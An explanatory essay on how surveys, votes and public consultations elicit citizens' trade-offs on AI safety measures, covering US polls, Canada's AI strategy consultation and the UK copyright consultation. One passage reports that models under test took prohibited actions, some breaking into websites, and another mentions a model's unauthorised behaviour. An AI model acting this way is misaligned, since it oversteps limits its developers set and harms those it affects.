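# Structured methods for asking citizens about trade-offs on AI risk

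## What citizens are asked about AI risk and what a usable answer contains

Structured methods for asking citizens about AI risk are surveys, votes and meetings in which people must choose between safety measures or say what they would give up to have them. An ordinary poll, by contrast, lets people approve each measure separately. Governments, researchers and some AI companies have turned to structured methods because some decisions about AI, such as how long to delay a capable new model for safety work, depend on what people value as well as on technical knowledge.

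Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, faced such a trade-off in November 2026. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that the company had put off training its next model by at least six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no specific incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights (the numbers produced by training, which a thief could use to run the model) and to improve its alignment, meaning how far a model behaves in line with human values and intentions. The delay meant losing ground to competitors. Amodei called the extra time "very substantial in a race" in which the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Daily Sabah, *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*).

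Six weeks is only one of the waiting periods under discussion. Anthropic will also try a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained model to help build a more powerful one, and Amodei wants an initial industry-wide wait of 60 to 90 days for such work, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary scheme, under which developers give the US government access to a new model for up to 30 days before trusted partners get it. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access*, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, objected that such a process would keep advanced tools from developers, businesses and security professionals who could benefit from them. These periods apply to different steps, but somebody has to set each one by weighing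 what an extra week of checking may prevent against what would be lost by waiting.

Specialists can estimate what that week of checking is likely to find, but their estimate does not settle how much delay to medical research, or how much lost ground to a foreign competitor, people should accept for it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, likewise thinks society will soon have to decide how much smarter than people AI may become, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) proposes that the public define the values and priorities and that experts work out the technical implementation. *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance*, from DemocracyNext, an organisation that works on public deliberation, describes a similar division, in which experts establish what is possible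 and public deliberation establishes what is desirable.

Values and beliefs about facts are hard to separate. Two people may disagree about a six-week delay because they care differently about safety, or because one of them believes the model is far more dangerous. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries and found the strongest preference for safety over innovation among those who saw AI as risky, unpredictable and likely to affect them personally. Part of what looks like a value in a survey may therefore be a belief about facts, and experts may know those facts better. A question that holds the facts fixed ("suppose that another month of testing would halve the chance of a serious accident") comes closer to measuring the value.

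Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, so the term covers different systems as the technology advances. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, lists its risks as loss of control over AI systems, misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and serious economic disruption. In June he had also asked for mandatory testing for risks from automated research and development, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The worry is that AI systems will produce their own successors. Loss of control already has small precedents. Daily Sabah notes that since July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta have all reported cases in which models under test took actions that their developers had not planned or had prohibited, and that some of the models broke into websites, so far without significant consequences. Amodei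 heads a company that sells frontier models, and other lists differ from his. Rose's, for example, also includes data privacy and social harms. The choice of which options to list in a consultation therefore determines a good deal of what the public can answer.

### Four ways of asking

A poll asks a sample of people fixed questions and reports the share who chose each answer. Most polls on AI policy ask about one measure or one worry at a time.

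Open comment is a consultation in which anyone, not just a selected sample, may submit free text. It can bring in arguments and proposals the organisers had not thought of.

In a referendum-style consultation, people answer yes or no to each measure separately, either in an actual vote or in a poll with the same format, so they can answer yes to every measure.

Structured elicitation is any method that limits how citizens can answer so that their answers show their priorities, the trade-offs they accept, or the specific actions they favor. Citizens may get a fixed number of votes or a budget, choose between whole packages, be rewarded for a specific proposal, or be briefed and discuss the issue before making a final choice.

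The categories overlap, since researchers often run a structured design as a survey of an ordinary polling sample. Lundgren and Tallberg did this when they asked respondents to compare two hypothetical regulatory proposals at a time. Structured elicitation differs in that it constrains the answers, and the same people may give answers that look quite different without that constraint.

### Three measures and money for two

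An invented example makes the methods easier to compare. A government is considering three measures for frontier AI:

- Measure A is independent testing before release. Outside examiners check a model before customers get it.
- Measure B is licensing of large training runs. A developer needs a permit before it trains a model above a certain size.
- Measure C is emergency shutdown capacity: the staff, equipment and legal authority to switch off a system that behaves dangerously.

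Each measure costs 40 units, and the budget is 80. The citizens fall into three equal groups. One wants A and B, another wants A and C, and the third wants B and C.

Two of the three groups want A, so two thirds of the citizens support it. The same is true of B and of C. All three measures would cost 120 units, but the government has 80, which is enough for any two. Whichever pair it picks, one group gets both measures it wanted and the other two groups get one each.

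Real measures seldom cost the same or appeal to groups of equal size. The symmetry rules out the easy answer of counting supporters and funding the most popular measure.

Direction and intensity come apart here. The direction of a preference is the side a person takes: for measure C or against it. Preference intensity is how much the person cares about the issue. Suppose that both groups that want C would give up their other measure before they gave up C, while the group that wants A and B has no strong feelings about either. The count of supporters has not moved, and each measure still has two thirds. Yet there is now a reason to put C in the final pair, which a count of supporters cannot reveal. (It leaves A and B level for the remaining place. Knowing how much people care does not break every tie.)

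A question can include a stated cost or a binding cost. A stated cost is a drawback that the question mentions but that does not limit the respondent's other choices. For example, a citizen asked "Would you support independent testing even though it costs 40 units?" can say yes, then say yes to the same question about licensing and about shutdown capacity, and approve 120 units of spending without noticing. A binding cost is a limit that makes choosing one option reduce what remains for the others. If the same citizen has only 80 units to spend, choosing testing and licensing leaves nothing for shutdown capacity.

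A binding cost in a survey limits the answers respondents can give, but they pay nothing themselves because no tax bill follows. It still puts them in the position of the people who make the real decision. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff, mostly from teams that train and run its models, to alignment, security and monitoring, and is moving more than 100 others. Those staff can't spend the same week building the next model, so the company had to choose.

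### Five tests of usable guidance

Below, public input counts as usable guidance if it passes five tests. These tests are a working standard that researchers have not agreed on.

1. The answers separate the options. An official who has money for two measures and learns that all three have majorities knows that the public favours safety, and knows nothing about which measure to drop. Lundgren and Tallberg had their respondents rate each proposal as well as choose between them, and on the seven-point rating scale even the less popular features scored above the midpoint. Anyone looking only for approval would have found it everywhere. A tie can still be informative. In the invented example, a good method would report an even split between three pairs, and the official would then know that public priorities leave the choice open.

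2. The answers show what people would give up. A trade-off is how much of one good a person would give up for a given amount of another, so an answer needs an amount in it, or at least a limit: a wait of 60 days is acceptable, for instance, and a wait of 90 is not. Developers already make such trades. When OpenAI held back its model GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, its head of safety systems said that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks and that the company had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour, as Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, reported. How citizens would strike balances like that one is much less clear. *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026), which concerns AI in legal work and not frontier systems, points out that earlier research measured how risky people find particular uses of AI but left their overall weighing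 of risks and benefits largely unknown.

3. The answers name an action and who must take it. "AI companies should be more careful" does neither. The law that Amodei proposes is far more specific, on the account in Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*: government agencies or licensed outside bodies would test models, regulators could block a release or a training run, and a qualified agency would set the capability thresholds. (The essay gives no values for the thresholds, so even this proposal is unfinished.) Measure A in the invented example fails the test as it stands, because "independent testing" leaves open who does the testing and whether a bad result can stop a release. Naming the actor also brings out whether that actor has any duty to listen. DemNext objects to the consultations that AI companies run themselves on just this ground: the companies set the agenda,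 and the public's input remains advisory.

4. The answers survive rewording and new information. Dreksler, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance*, reviewed surveys mostly from 2023 and earlier, and warn that simple differences in terminology can yield vastly different responses. Asking about automation within five years or within a lifetime can have the same effect. Forcing a choice does not cure this. In *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance* (2026), 1,649 American adults chose between values for AI, two at a time, and met every pair twice with the order reversed. Their two answers agreed about 79% of the time, where tossing a coin would give 50%. The paper reads the disagreements as indifference, partly because people took nine seconds longer over those pairs. That is plausible, but reversing the order is a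 mild test, and a change of wording might do more. New information is a different matter, since people ought to change their minds when they learn something relevant. Lundgren and Tallberg define preferences as evaluations "sufficiently stable to guide decisions, yet sensitive to context and information". Someone who favours a long delay may want a shorter one on hearing Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of the main Chinese developers. If the survey never mentioned the gap, its result could be out of date as soon as the respondents read a newspaper.

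5. It is clear whom the respondents represent. Lundgren and Tallberg set quotas for age, gender and education in each country so that the samples would resemble the national population. They also found that people with high education, high income and managerial or professional jobs put less weight on safety over innovation than everyone else did. A consultation that attracted mostly such people would understate the public's preference for safety, and its organisers might never find out. DemNext complains that some company consultations used narrow samples and filtered out people who knew nothing about AI, which is a strange way to learn what the public thinks. Even a good national sample leaves out people abroad whom the same models affect. And this test pulls against the demand for informed answers, because people who have spent a weekend with briefing papers and expert witnesses know more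 than the population they came from, and may no longer think as it does.

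## Why polls find majorities for almost every AI safeguard

American pollsters have asked about dozens of AI safeguards since early 2025, and nearly all of them have won majorities. These results do not provide usable guidance because they do not distinguish between the options.

### What the polls asked

The AI Policy Institute polled 1,007 likely US voters online on 10 and 11 June 2026. Its report, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), gives most prominence to the 86% who agreed that "There should be a guaranteed 'off switch' for the most powerful AI systems." The full list of questions, in the institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), includes eleven that each ask about a single measure, and all eleven measures won a majority.

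| Measure | Arguments in the question | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems | None | 86% | 6% |
| Action by Congress on the risk of losing control | None | 84% | 7% |
| No smarter-than-human AI until companies can show control | None | 82% | 8% |
| Mandatory safety tests before release | Both sides | 71% | 13% |
| Cybersecurity requirements for developers | Both sides | 70% | 14% |
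| Protection for whistleblowers at AI companies | Both sides | 69% | 14% |
| Formal safety review before release | Both sides | 65% | 19% |
| Limits on sharing AI with adversary nations | Both sides | 64% | 16% |
| A basis in law for the federal AI testing office | Both sides | 64% | 17% |
| Government tests for national security risks | Both sides | 59% | 23% |
| Shared safety standards with other countries | Both sides | 55% | 26% |

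The table would be little help to an official who had time for only two of these measures, because support for six of them lies between 64% and 71% and the poll's margin of error is 4.2 points. The eleven separate majorities also don't show that a majority wants the whole list. Testing has 71% support, cybersecurity 70% and whistleblower protection 69%, but the share of voters who want all three could be anywhere from 10%, if different people withheld their support each time, to 69%, if the same people did. Finding the actual share requires counting the respondents who supported all three.

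The 86% is also hard to act on because the question didn't define an off switch. The AI Policy Institute lists several candidates, including controls on specialised hardware, withdrawing a deployed model from its users, and cutting the power at a data centre. It adds that researchers have long treated reliable shutdown as an open problem, so nobody yet knows how to provide the "guaranteed" off switch in the question.

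Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, found the same enthusiasm using a different kind of question. In March and April 2025 they surveyed 2,000 adults from the national panel of RAND, the research organisation where all three work. They asked how important it was that systems which "rival or exceed human levels of capability" should "be monitored for safety and overseen by a responsible entity". On a ten-point scale, 78% chose 6 or higher and 48% chose 10. Few people would object to a responsible entity, though, and the question's two examples, the US government and a non-profit organisation, are very different bodies. When the researchers then asked whom people would trust most to manage and operate such systems, the most common answer was "none of the above". They treat this answer as having no opinion, but it could as easily mean distrust of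 everyone on the list.

The third survey is much smaller. In March 2025 Short and Casper put 18 proposals to 300 working adults in California, Illinois and New York, and 17 won a majority. According to their report, *Public Perspectives on AI Governance* (2025), three quarters of all answers were "support" or "strong support", and even among conservative-leaning respondents the share was 67%. Support was highest for labelling AI-generated content, at 91% on average, and lowest for slowing the overall pace of AI development, at 38%. A sample of 300 people from three Democratic-leaning states is a poor guide to the country, but the larger surveys found the same pattern.

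### Why people say yes

Some people will agree with almost any statement in a questionnaire. Survey researchers call this acquiescence, or agreement bias, and *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), which looks for the same habit in AI systems, cites an estimate that puts its size at around 10%. The format matters here: *Acquiescence Bias and Criterion Validity*, a study of political surveys, notes that asking people to agree or disagree can inflate endorsement. The top three rows of the table above all come from agree-or-disagree questions. (The format is hard to escape. Lundgren and Tallberg, whose main experiment forced people to choose, still opened by asking how far they agreed that AI requires regulation.)

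Agreement bias cannot explain all of the support, since subtracting ten points from the 86% for an off switch would still leave 76%. In the June poll, voters also chose between pairs of described approaches, with no statement to agree with. They preferred required government review of advanced models to voluntary review by 65% to 22%, and government-led standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%. The standard way to measure the bias is to give a random half of the sample the opposite statement, which the institute's list does not include. Here it would be that powerful AI systems do not need an off switch. If many people agreed with that too, the 86% would be much weaker evidence of support.

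Careless answers can distort poll results in a similar way. The AI Policy Institute recruited from opt-in online panels and gave less weight to people who failed its attention checks. *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias* traces one puzzling result about political beliefs to inattentive and fraudulent answers in an earlier survey's panel, and warns that attention checks do not fully solve the problem.

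People's lack of information may also explain these majorities. Someone who has never thought about licensing or model testing may support it because it sounds prudent. AI is a new political issue. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked Americans whether Kamala Harris would have handled eight policy areas better or worse than Donald Trump, AI regulation drew the largest share of "about the same" answers, at 24%. The centre suggests the issue's novelty as one reason.

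*Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of registered voters, gave respondents a short briefing on each policy and arguments on both sides before asking for a recommendation. Very large majorities in both parties still endorsed seven proposals. This counts against ignorance as the main cause of the majorities, because briefing people should then have shrunk them. But respondents judged the proposals one at a time, so the survey could not show which ones they would give up if they had to choose.

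Poll respondents can support one measure without giving up support for another. In the RAND survey, 78% rated oversight 6 or higher, and 72% rated American leadership in AI 6 or higher. The format didn't require respondents to say which should take priority if the two conflicted.

People give AI low priority when they have to weigh it against other issues. Jain, in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters from May and June 2026, in which 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, likewise found that people in five countries ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment. These results show how much people care about AI compared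 with other national problems, but not which AI safeguard they would keep if they could keep only one. To learn that, researchers would have to give people the same list of safeguards and limit how many they could choose. Support concentrated on a few measures would show that people have priorities that polls without a limit miss, while evenly spread support would show that they have few.

The last and simplest explanation is that people do want many safeguards. They can consistently want models tested, secured against theft and open to whistleblowers. Respondents also reject some proposals, and only 16% in the June poll would bar states from regulating AI. Voters preferred a temporary ban on more powerful systems to no regulation, by 63% to 17%, but they preferred mandatory guardrails to the ban, by 66% to 21%, and guardrails to no regulation, by 78% to 8%. These preferences form a consistent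 order, with guardrails first and no regulation last. Opposition to data centres also fell when guardrails were on offer: 57% wanted to keep new ones out of their community when the alternative was a data centre with no AI-specific rules, but only 38% did when the alternative came with guardrails. These results back up the AI Policy Institute's view that support for a ban on more powerful systems is mostly a refusal to leave AI unregulated.

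The RAND data also suggest that people weren't answering at random. Sargent and colleagues tested whether a person's score for monitoring predicted whom they would trust to run advanced AI, holding age, sex, income and views on American and Chinese leadership constant. Each extra point on the scale raised the odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above" by about 23% and cut the odds of choosing "no oversight necessary" by about 27%.

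On this evidence, most of the approval is probably sincere, with some inflation in the agree-or-disagree items. But approval doesn't show which safeguards people would put first. In June, voters ranked whole regimes (guardrails, a ban or nothing), and their ranking did not cover the decisions within the guardrails.

### Questions that mention a cost

One obvious fix is to name the drawback in the question. Fathom, an American nonprofit that works on AI governance, designed a survey that does this. Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026) reports that Forbes Tate Partners ran it online with 2,036 people between 29 January and 4 February 2026. According to Fathom's *AI Governance*, people rated twenty principles for a good future with AI, then answered questions that attached drawbacks to those principles, and finally chose between principles that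 might conflict.

When Fathom asked people to rate principles without mentioning costs, child safety came first, with 90% calling it very important, and accountability for harm came second. Adding a cost made little difference to the leading principles, as Fathom also concludes. In the versions with costs, 87% still thought accountability was important "even if this creates liability risks for companies", and 86% thought verification, meaning checks that AI systems meet a standard, was important "even if it slows innovation".

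By contrast, support for international cooperation fell when people faced trade-offs. Without any trade-off, 83% supported slowing the development of AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people at most intellectual work) until its risks are better understood. When the slowdown depended on international coordination, people split nearly evenly. Support fell again, from 47% to 34% according to Axios, when coordination meant that the United States would give up some control over its own AI decisions.

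The 83% looks strange next to the 38% that Short and Casper found for slowing AI. The samples and the technology differ, but I would not be surprised if the wording explained much of the gap.

A slowdown until the risks are better understood is a precaution with a stated end, while slowing the overall pace of AI has no stated purpose or limit.

In Fathom's either/or question on the same conflict, 49% chose international coordination on AGI and 41% chose full American control of the country's own AI path. Republicans were the only group to prefer control. Support for coordination at the expense of American control was therefore 34% in one format and 49% in another. A choice between two positions may push undecided people to take a side, but a diplomat who wanted to know whether the public would accept a treaty could cite either number.

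Nearly everyone endorsed child safety as a principle, but even this issue divided people once it became a decision about how long to wait before releasing a product. Fathom's executive summary of the survey describes the public as split between requiring verification before a product launches and allowing faster deployment with continued monitoring. Regulators have to settle this kind of question.

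In its March 2025 poll *How Voters View AI Safety and Innovation*, Change Research asked 2,299 registered voters to weigh AI safety against innovation in a single question. Strict government rules "to make AI safe and fair, even if it slows innovation" had the support of 62%, while only 20% preferred fewer rules to promote innovation and competitiveness, even at greater risk. In the same poll, 65% called preserving the American lead over China a worthwhile goal.

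A year later the firm asked voters to weigh stricter AI rules against competition with China. Swartz reports in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* that a majority of 2,702 registered voters, surveyed from 3 to 7 April 2026, preferred stricter rules even if that meant potentially ceding the lead in AI to China. On those terms, more Republicans favoured regulation than opposed it. The word "potentially" makes the trade-off much milder, since a voter can choose strict rules and still hope to keep the lead.

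Gallup found a still larger margin. In *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, Vigers and Lall report that 80% of adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% put speed first.

### Sponsors and their wording

Several of these organisations have a stake in the answers. Axios' *How AI policy aligns with what voters want* (2023) describes the AI Policy Institute as an advocate of "political solutions to potential catastrophic risks" from AI, and the institute wrote and ran the June poll. The institute states that most policy questions paired each option with its strongest objection, but the question behind its 78% to 8% result did not. It presented guardrails as a way to prevent bioweapons and keep AI under human control, without mentioning any downside, and it listed no benefits of avoiding regulation,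 such as faster medical research or lower prices.

The institute has submitted to a tougher check. After criticism of its earlier polls on SB 1047, a California bill to impose safety requirements on developers of large models, its director wrote new questions together with an economist who opposed the bill. More than six in ten voters were still in favour, according to the AI Policy Institute's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*. Friendly wording may therefore enlarge the institute's majorities, but it probably does not create them. (The institute also points to a 2023 exercise in which the pollster YouGov repeated some of its questions and got similar results. YouGov used identical wording, so the exercise tested the panel and left the wording alone.)

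Fathom takes money from philanthropists and none from corporations, and its interest is in policy. Its press release, *Americans Want Trust, Accountability, and Independent Expertise as AI Guardrails*, linked the survey to state bills on independent verification of AI products, and verification was among the survey's most popular principles. RAND's researchers wrote their own question for RAND's own panel. Short and Casper's survey came out of MATS, a programme that trains researchers in AI alignment, governance and security. Change Research presented its surveys as its own work and invited readers to sign up for its data service. Its 2025 wording was unbalanced because it described one side as "safe and fair" and associated the other with more risk.

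Gallup's partner, the Special Competitive Studies Project, is a think tank concerned with American technological competitiveness, so it had little reason to want a large majority for slower development. But the wording may still have raised support, because the question asked people to "maintain" something they may have assumed already existed, and data security is popular in its own right.

Complaints about AI polling also come from people who want less regulation. In *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), the technology policy think tank ITIF accuses the firm Blue Rose Research of using leading questions and false choices in a poll designed to test Democratic messages. ITIF still accepts that the public's anxieties about AI are real.

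### Whether a mentioned cost changes the choice

The results on costs could mean that support for safeguards is robust. They could also mean that people accept a cost as easily as they accepted the safeguard, because a question that only mentions a cost doesn't make them give anything up.

These majorities seem robust because different organisations, using different wordings in different years, keep finding the same side ahead, usually by a wide margin. The evidence suggests that Americans would not stop supporting AI safety rules when they hear the word "innovation".

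The other reading is that the majorities result from how the questions are asked. None of the wordings quoted above specifies how much would be lost. "Slows innovation" could mean a delay of two weeks or ten years, so each respondent can imagine one that seems bearable. Accepting a loss in one answer also doesn't limit what respondents can accept in the next, so they can agree to more in total than they would tolerate, as the citizen in the invented example did.

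But support for international cooperation dropped by 13 points when the question mentioned American control, which many respondents want to keep. Inattention to costs is therefore a poor explanation for the steady support for accountability. More likely, many respondents saw no cost in accountability. Liability falls on companies, and making companies answer for harm is much of what accountability means. In the June poll, 56% of voters were more concerned than excited about the growth of AI, and some of them may see slower innovation as a benefit.

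Most people in the United States therefore do seem to support AI safeguards, but the limits of that support are unknown. A pollster could begin to find them by asking randomly assigned groups about the same safety rule, telling each group that it would delay new medical uses of AI by a different amount, such as one month, one year or five years. If support stayed at 80% in every group, people would not be weighing the delay. If support fell as the delay grew, the delay at which it dropped below half would give a regulator a first estimate of how long the public would be willing to wait.

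## Open comment and yes-or-no votes on AI policy

In open comment, a nurse or a chip engineer can raise a problem that no official had thought of, whereas people who answer a poll can react only to the safeguards on the pollster's list. A referendum gives people less room to explain their views but more power, because a yes-or-no vote can make law. Neither open comment nor a referendum requires people to choose between measures, which limits what officials can learn from them.

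### From notice to official response

An open consultation has four steps: notice, submission, sorting and official response. In the US, the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires agencies to publish most proposed federal regulations and let the public comment before they take effect (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025, *Lost in Translation*). A government drafting a national AI strategy usually has more freedom to decide what to ask, how long to accept comments and how to reply.

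Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED) consulted the public on a new AI strategy from 1 to 31 October 2025. According to ISED's *Engagements on Canada’s Next AI Strategy* (2026), the consultation had 26 questions under eight themes, and a task force of experts wrote 32 reports alongside it. Three questions concerned safe AI and public trust, and three concerned security. Most of the rest asked how to do things the government already wanted to do, such as which supports would make Canadian AI companies "own the podium". No question asked what people would give up for safety. One asked for the most important steps to build confidence in AI, which is close to asking for priorities, but ISED's summary doesn't rank the answers.

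More than 11,300 people and organisations took part, a record for the department. They gave about 64,600 answers, or fewer than six each on average, so most of them must have skipped at least half of the questions. About 83% wrote as individuals. Only 3,146 gave an age group, and 5% of those were 65 or older. Of the 1,860 who named a sector, 35% worked in information technology. Quebec has more than a fifth of Canada's population but accounted for 7.6% of respondents who gave a location. ISED could not have corrected for age by giving more weight to underrepresented groups, as pollsters do, because nearly three quarters of respondents did not state their age.

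ISED used language models from Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to sort the answers. The models cleaned up the text and assigned each answer to themes and subthemes, and staff checked the work at several stages. ISED was satisfied that the system put at least 90% of answers in the right category. At that rate, as many as 6,460 answers could have been misplaced.

In February 2026 ISED published a summary of the submissions, which reports what respondents "strongly emphasized" or "urged" but not how many did so. The government released the strategy itself on 4 June (Government of Canada, *Minister Solomon highlights Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, 2026). ISED's *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* cites the 11,000 submissions and describes the government's policy as "exactly the pragmatic and prudent approach Canadians told us they wanted". The summary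 offers little support for this claim, because it describes respondents as divided between optimism and scepticism about AI and gives no figures to show which side was larger.

For *We ran the numbers on Canada’s AI consultation*, the technology news site BetaKit searched the submissions for words connected with four themes. Words about the economic benefits of AI appeared in 35.6% of entries and words about its harms in 34.6%. By theme, economic growth came up in 35%, ethical harms in 32%, environmental harms in 27% and productivity in 21%. These counts are better than nothing, but they only measure vocabulary. Someone who wrote that privacy rules would hurt small companies would have added to the count for harms.

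The official summary of the experts' reports also showed less disagreement than the reports themselves. In *An Illusion of Consensus*, the Canadian law professor Geist (2026) points to the reports on trust and safety, in which some task force members wanted regulation quickly and others warned that broad rules would slow deployment and put Canadian firms at a disadvantage. Geist argues that the government's summary presented trust as an objective everyone shared. He used two AI chatbots to summarise the reports for his comparison, so he can't show whether ISED's models or its staff removed the disagreement. Another law professor, Scassa, notes in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation* that people also put a favourable spin on documents without AI, and she credits ISED with publishing the material that made such criticism possible. She also found that the body of the summary included calls for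 strict regulation and penalties while its conclusion settled on certification, audits and AI literacy, which she calls a "rather convenient consensus".

### The People's Consultation

Some of the government's critics had refused to take part. More than 160 organisations and experts signed an open letter in October 2025 against the government's "national sprint", and on 21 January 2026 they opened their own consultation. ICLMG's *Civil Society Launches People's Consultation on AI* (2026), from a Canadian civil liberties coalition, sets out their complaints that thirty days was too short for the people most affected by AI, that industry dominated the task force, and that the questions favoured economic benefits over harms.

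The People's Consultation stayed open for about two months. People could send a basic submission, write an advanced one if they had expertise, or hold a small local meeting and report on it, according to Future of Good's *People’s Consultation on AI launched as antidote to Canada’s 30-day rapid sprint* (2026). The organisers supplied background reading and discussion guides. They received 65 submissions and sent them to the prime minister and two other ministers on 30 March, according to Future of Good's *People’s Consultation on AI attracts 65 submissions to feds* (2026).

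Sixty-five submissions is far fewer than 11,300, though some came from groups. Marita (2026), a participant who posted the organisers' covering letter to a mailing list, counted twelve from local meetings. The submissions could be specific. The Canadian Muslim Lawyers Association, for example, asked for mandatory equity and human rights assessments of public-sector AI systems, so an official would know what to do and which bodies would have to do it.

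The organisers had not set out to sample Canadians either. They wanted to escape what they saw as an industry-dominated frame, and their consultation attracted people who shared that aim. According to the covering letter, these groups had stayed out of the October consultation because of protest and lack of capacity. ISED's summary of the official results therefore lacks the views of some of the government's strongest critics, who chose not to take part, and this limits what it can show about public opinion.

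### Copyright in Washington and London

The Trump administration took comments on its AI Action Plan from 6 February to 15 March 2025. The notice in the Federal Register (2025) invited views on the "priority policy actions" that would sustain and enhance American dominance in AI. The White House (2025) described the comment period as seven weeks, but it lasted little more than five. The official collection, NITRD's *Comments Received in Response to: Request for Information*, holds 10,068 responses. Officials had removed duplicates, so the collection is easier to read but doesn't show how many people sent the same text.

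That page publishes the comments without summarising them. According to *AI in every home*, a partial summary by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, 755 comments came from organisations and more than 9,000 from individuals, nearly all of whom worried about copyright infringement in the training of AI models. The plan, published on 23 July, did not cover copyright. It also had no new privacy protections or guardrails for high-risk uses, both of which organisations had often requested. It did take up their calls for AI education, more energy for data centres and cooperation between government and companies.

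These results don't prove that officials ignored individuals and listened to companies. The administration may have wanted data centres anyway, and President Trump did discuss copyright in the speech that launched the plan, arguing that enforcement should not hold back innovation. But readers of the plan cannot tell why it leaves out the concern that nearly every individual raised. The plan is advisory, and the request for comments did not require the government to answer them.

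The British government asked about copyright directly. Its consultation ran from 17 December 2024 to 25 February 2025 and offered four options for the use of protected works in AI training. The UK government's *Copyright and artificial intelligence statement of progress* (2025) gives the split among those who answered through the online survey:

| Option | Support |
|---|---|
| Require a licence in all cases | 88% |
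| Leave the law as it is | 7% |
| Allow training unless the owner opts out (the government's preference) | 3% |
| Allow training with no opt-out | 0.5% |

Unlike the American polls on AI safeguards, this question clearly separated the options, because respondents could prefer only one. But the people who answered had a direct stake. Most responses reflected the views of rights holders and the creative industries, and more than 3,000 followed templates circulated by interested groups. Most of the technology companies that replied favoured one of the two exceptions. The 88% is therefore much better evidence of what writers, musicians and artists think than of what the British public thinks.

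In March 2026 the UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) announced that the opt-out was no longer its preferred way forward. It did not adopt the option with 88% support. It concluded instead that there was no consensus and that it needed more evidence. Opponents of the opt-out had won something like a veto, at least for the time being. (The consultation page, UK government's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, now carries a label that attributes it to the Starmer government of 2024 to 2026, so a later government may not feel committed to this position.)

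### What officials can learn from comments

The British consultation also produced an argument that a poll would probably have missed. The government had offered the opt-out partly to attract AI development, but some respondents from the AI and research sectors objected that it would be stricter than other countries' rules and so would not make Britain competitive. One such comment can be more useful to officials than a thousand signatures, because it gives them a reason to think their plan may not achieve its own aim. Other respondents proposed options the government had not listed, such as a narrower exception for research.

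Comments can expose overlooked harms in the same way. ISED recorded complaints from artists and Indigenous communities about the use of their creative work without permission or payment, although none of its 26 questions mentioned copyright by name. Establishing that a harm exists doesn't require a representative sample, and one credible report is enough to justify looking into it.

In American rulemaking, comments also form part of the legal record. If an agency adopts a regulation without dealing with a serious objection, opponents can ask a court to strike the regulation down. This protection makes rulemaking slow and laborious. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo 2026) describes a recent change to a single number in the American standard for fine particles in the air. The agency took three years, processed 700,000 comments and wrote an explanation of some 200 pages. A rule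 on frontier AI that took three years would be several generations of models out of date when it was issued.

Open comments cannot show how common a view is, because people choose whether to submit them, and those with time, money or a professional interest are more likely to do so. Aaronson and Moreno compared AI consultations in Australia (510 submissions), the United States (326) and Colombia (73, including 42 from academics). They fairly criticise all three governments for hearing from less than one per cent of the population, but self-selection is the main problem. A national poll of 1,000 people reaches far less than one per cent of Americans and can still describe their views reasonably well, because its organisers choose whom to ask.

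The American case in that comparison is the closest to frontier AI. In 2024 a US agency asked whether developers should make the weights of powerful models freely available. Individuals sent 241 of the 326 comments, and 81 of them were anonymous. The anonymous writers strongly favoured open models. They may have been hobbyists, employees of AI companies or a few people writing repeatedly, and officials reading the comments could not tell which.

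Commenters' priorities are equally hard to work out. A commenter can ask for independent testing, licensing, emergency shutdown capacity and lower taxes, all in one letter. Someone who writes about a single measure may care most about it or may simply know most about it. Officials considering a 60-day wait before the release of new models should ask for comments, because developers, hospitals and security researchers know what problems the wait would cause them. But officials need another method to find out whether the public would accept those problems.

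### Letting AI sort the comments

The UK promised that a person would read every response to its consultation without using AI, and it assigned about 80 officials to the job. The officials noticed that people who supported licensing often also supported transparency about training data. They could therefore identify which combinations of policies respondents favoured, even combinations the consultation had not asked about. Polls that report only the majority on each question don't show these combinations.

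Canada's use of AI saved months, but a critic in BetaKit's *Canada’s new AI strategy is off to a bad start* objects that ISED did not disclose its prompts, classification criteria or thresholds. Caputo proposes that American agencies address this sort of problem by keeping a file on each AI system they use in an official action, with its purpose, test results and the version in use. He hopes that agencies could then use AI to process masses of comments, while courts, legislators and the public used it to check the agencies' reasoning.

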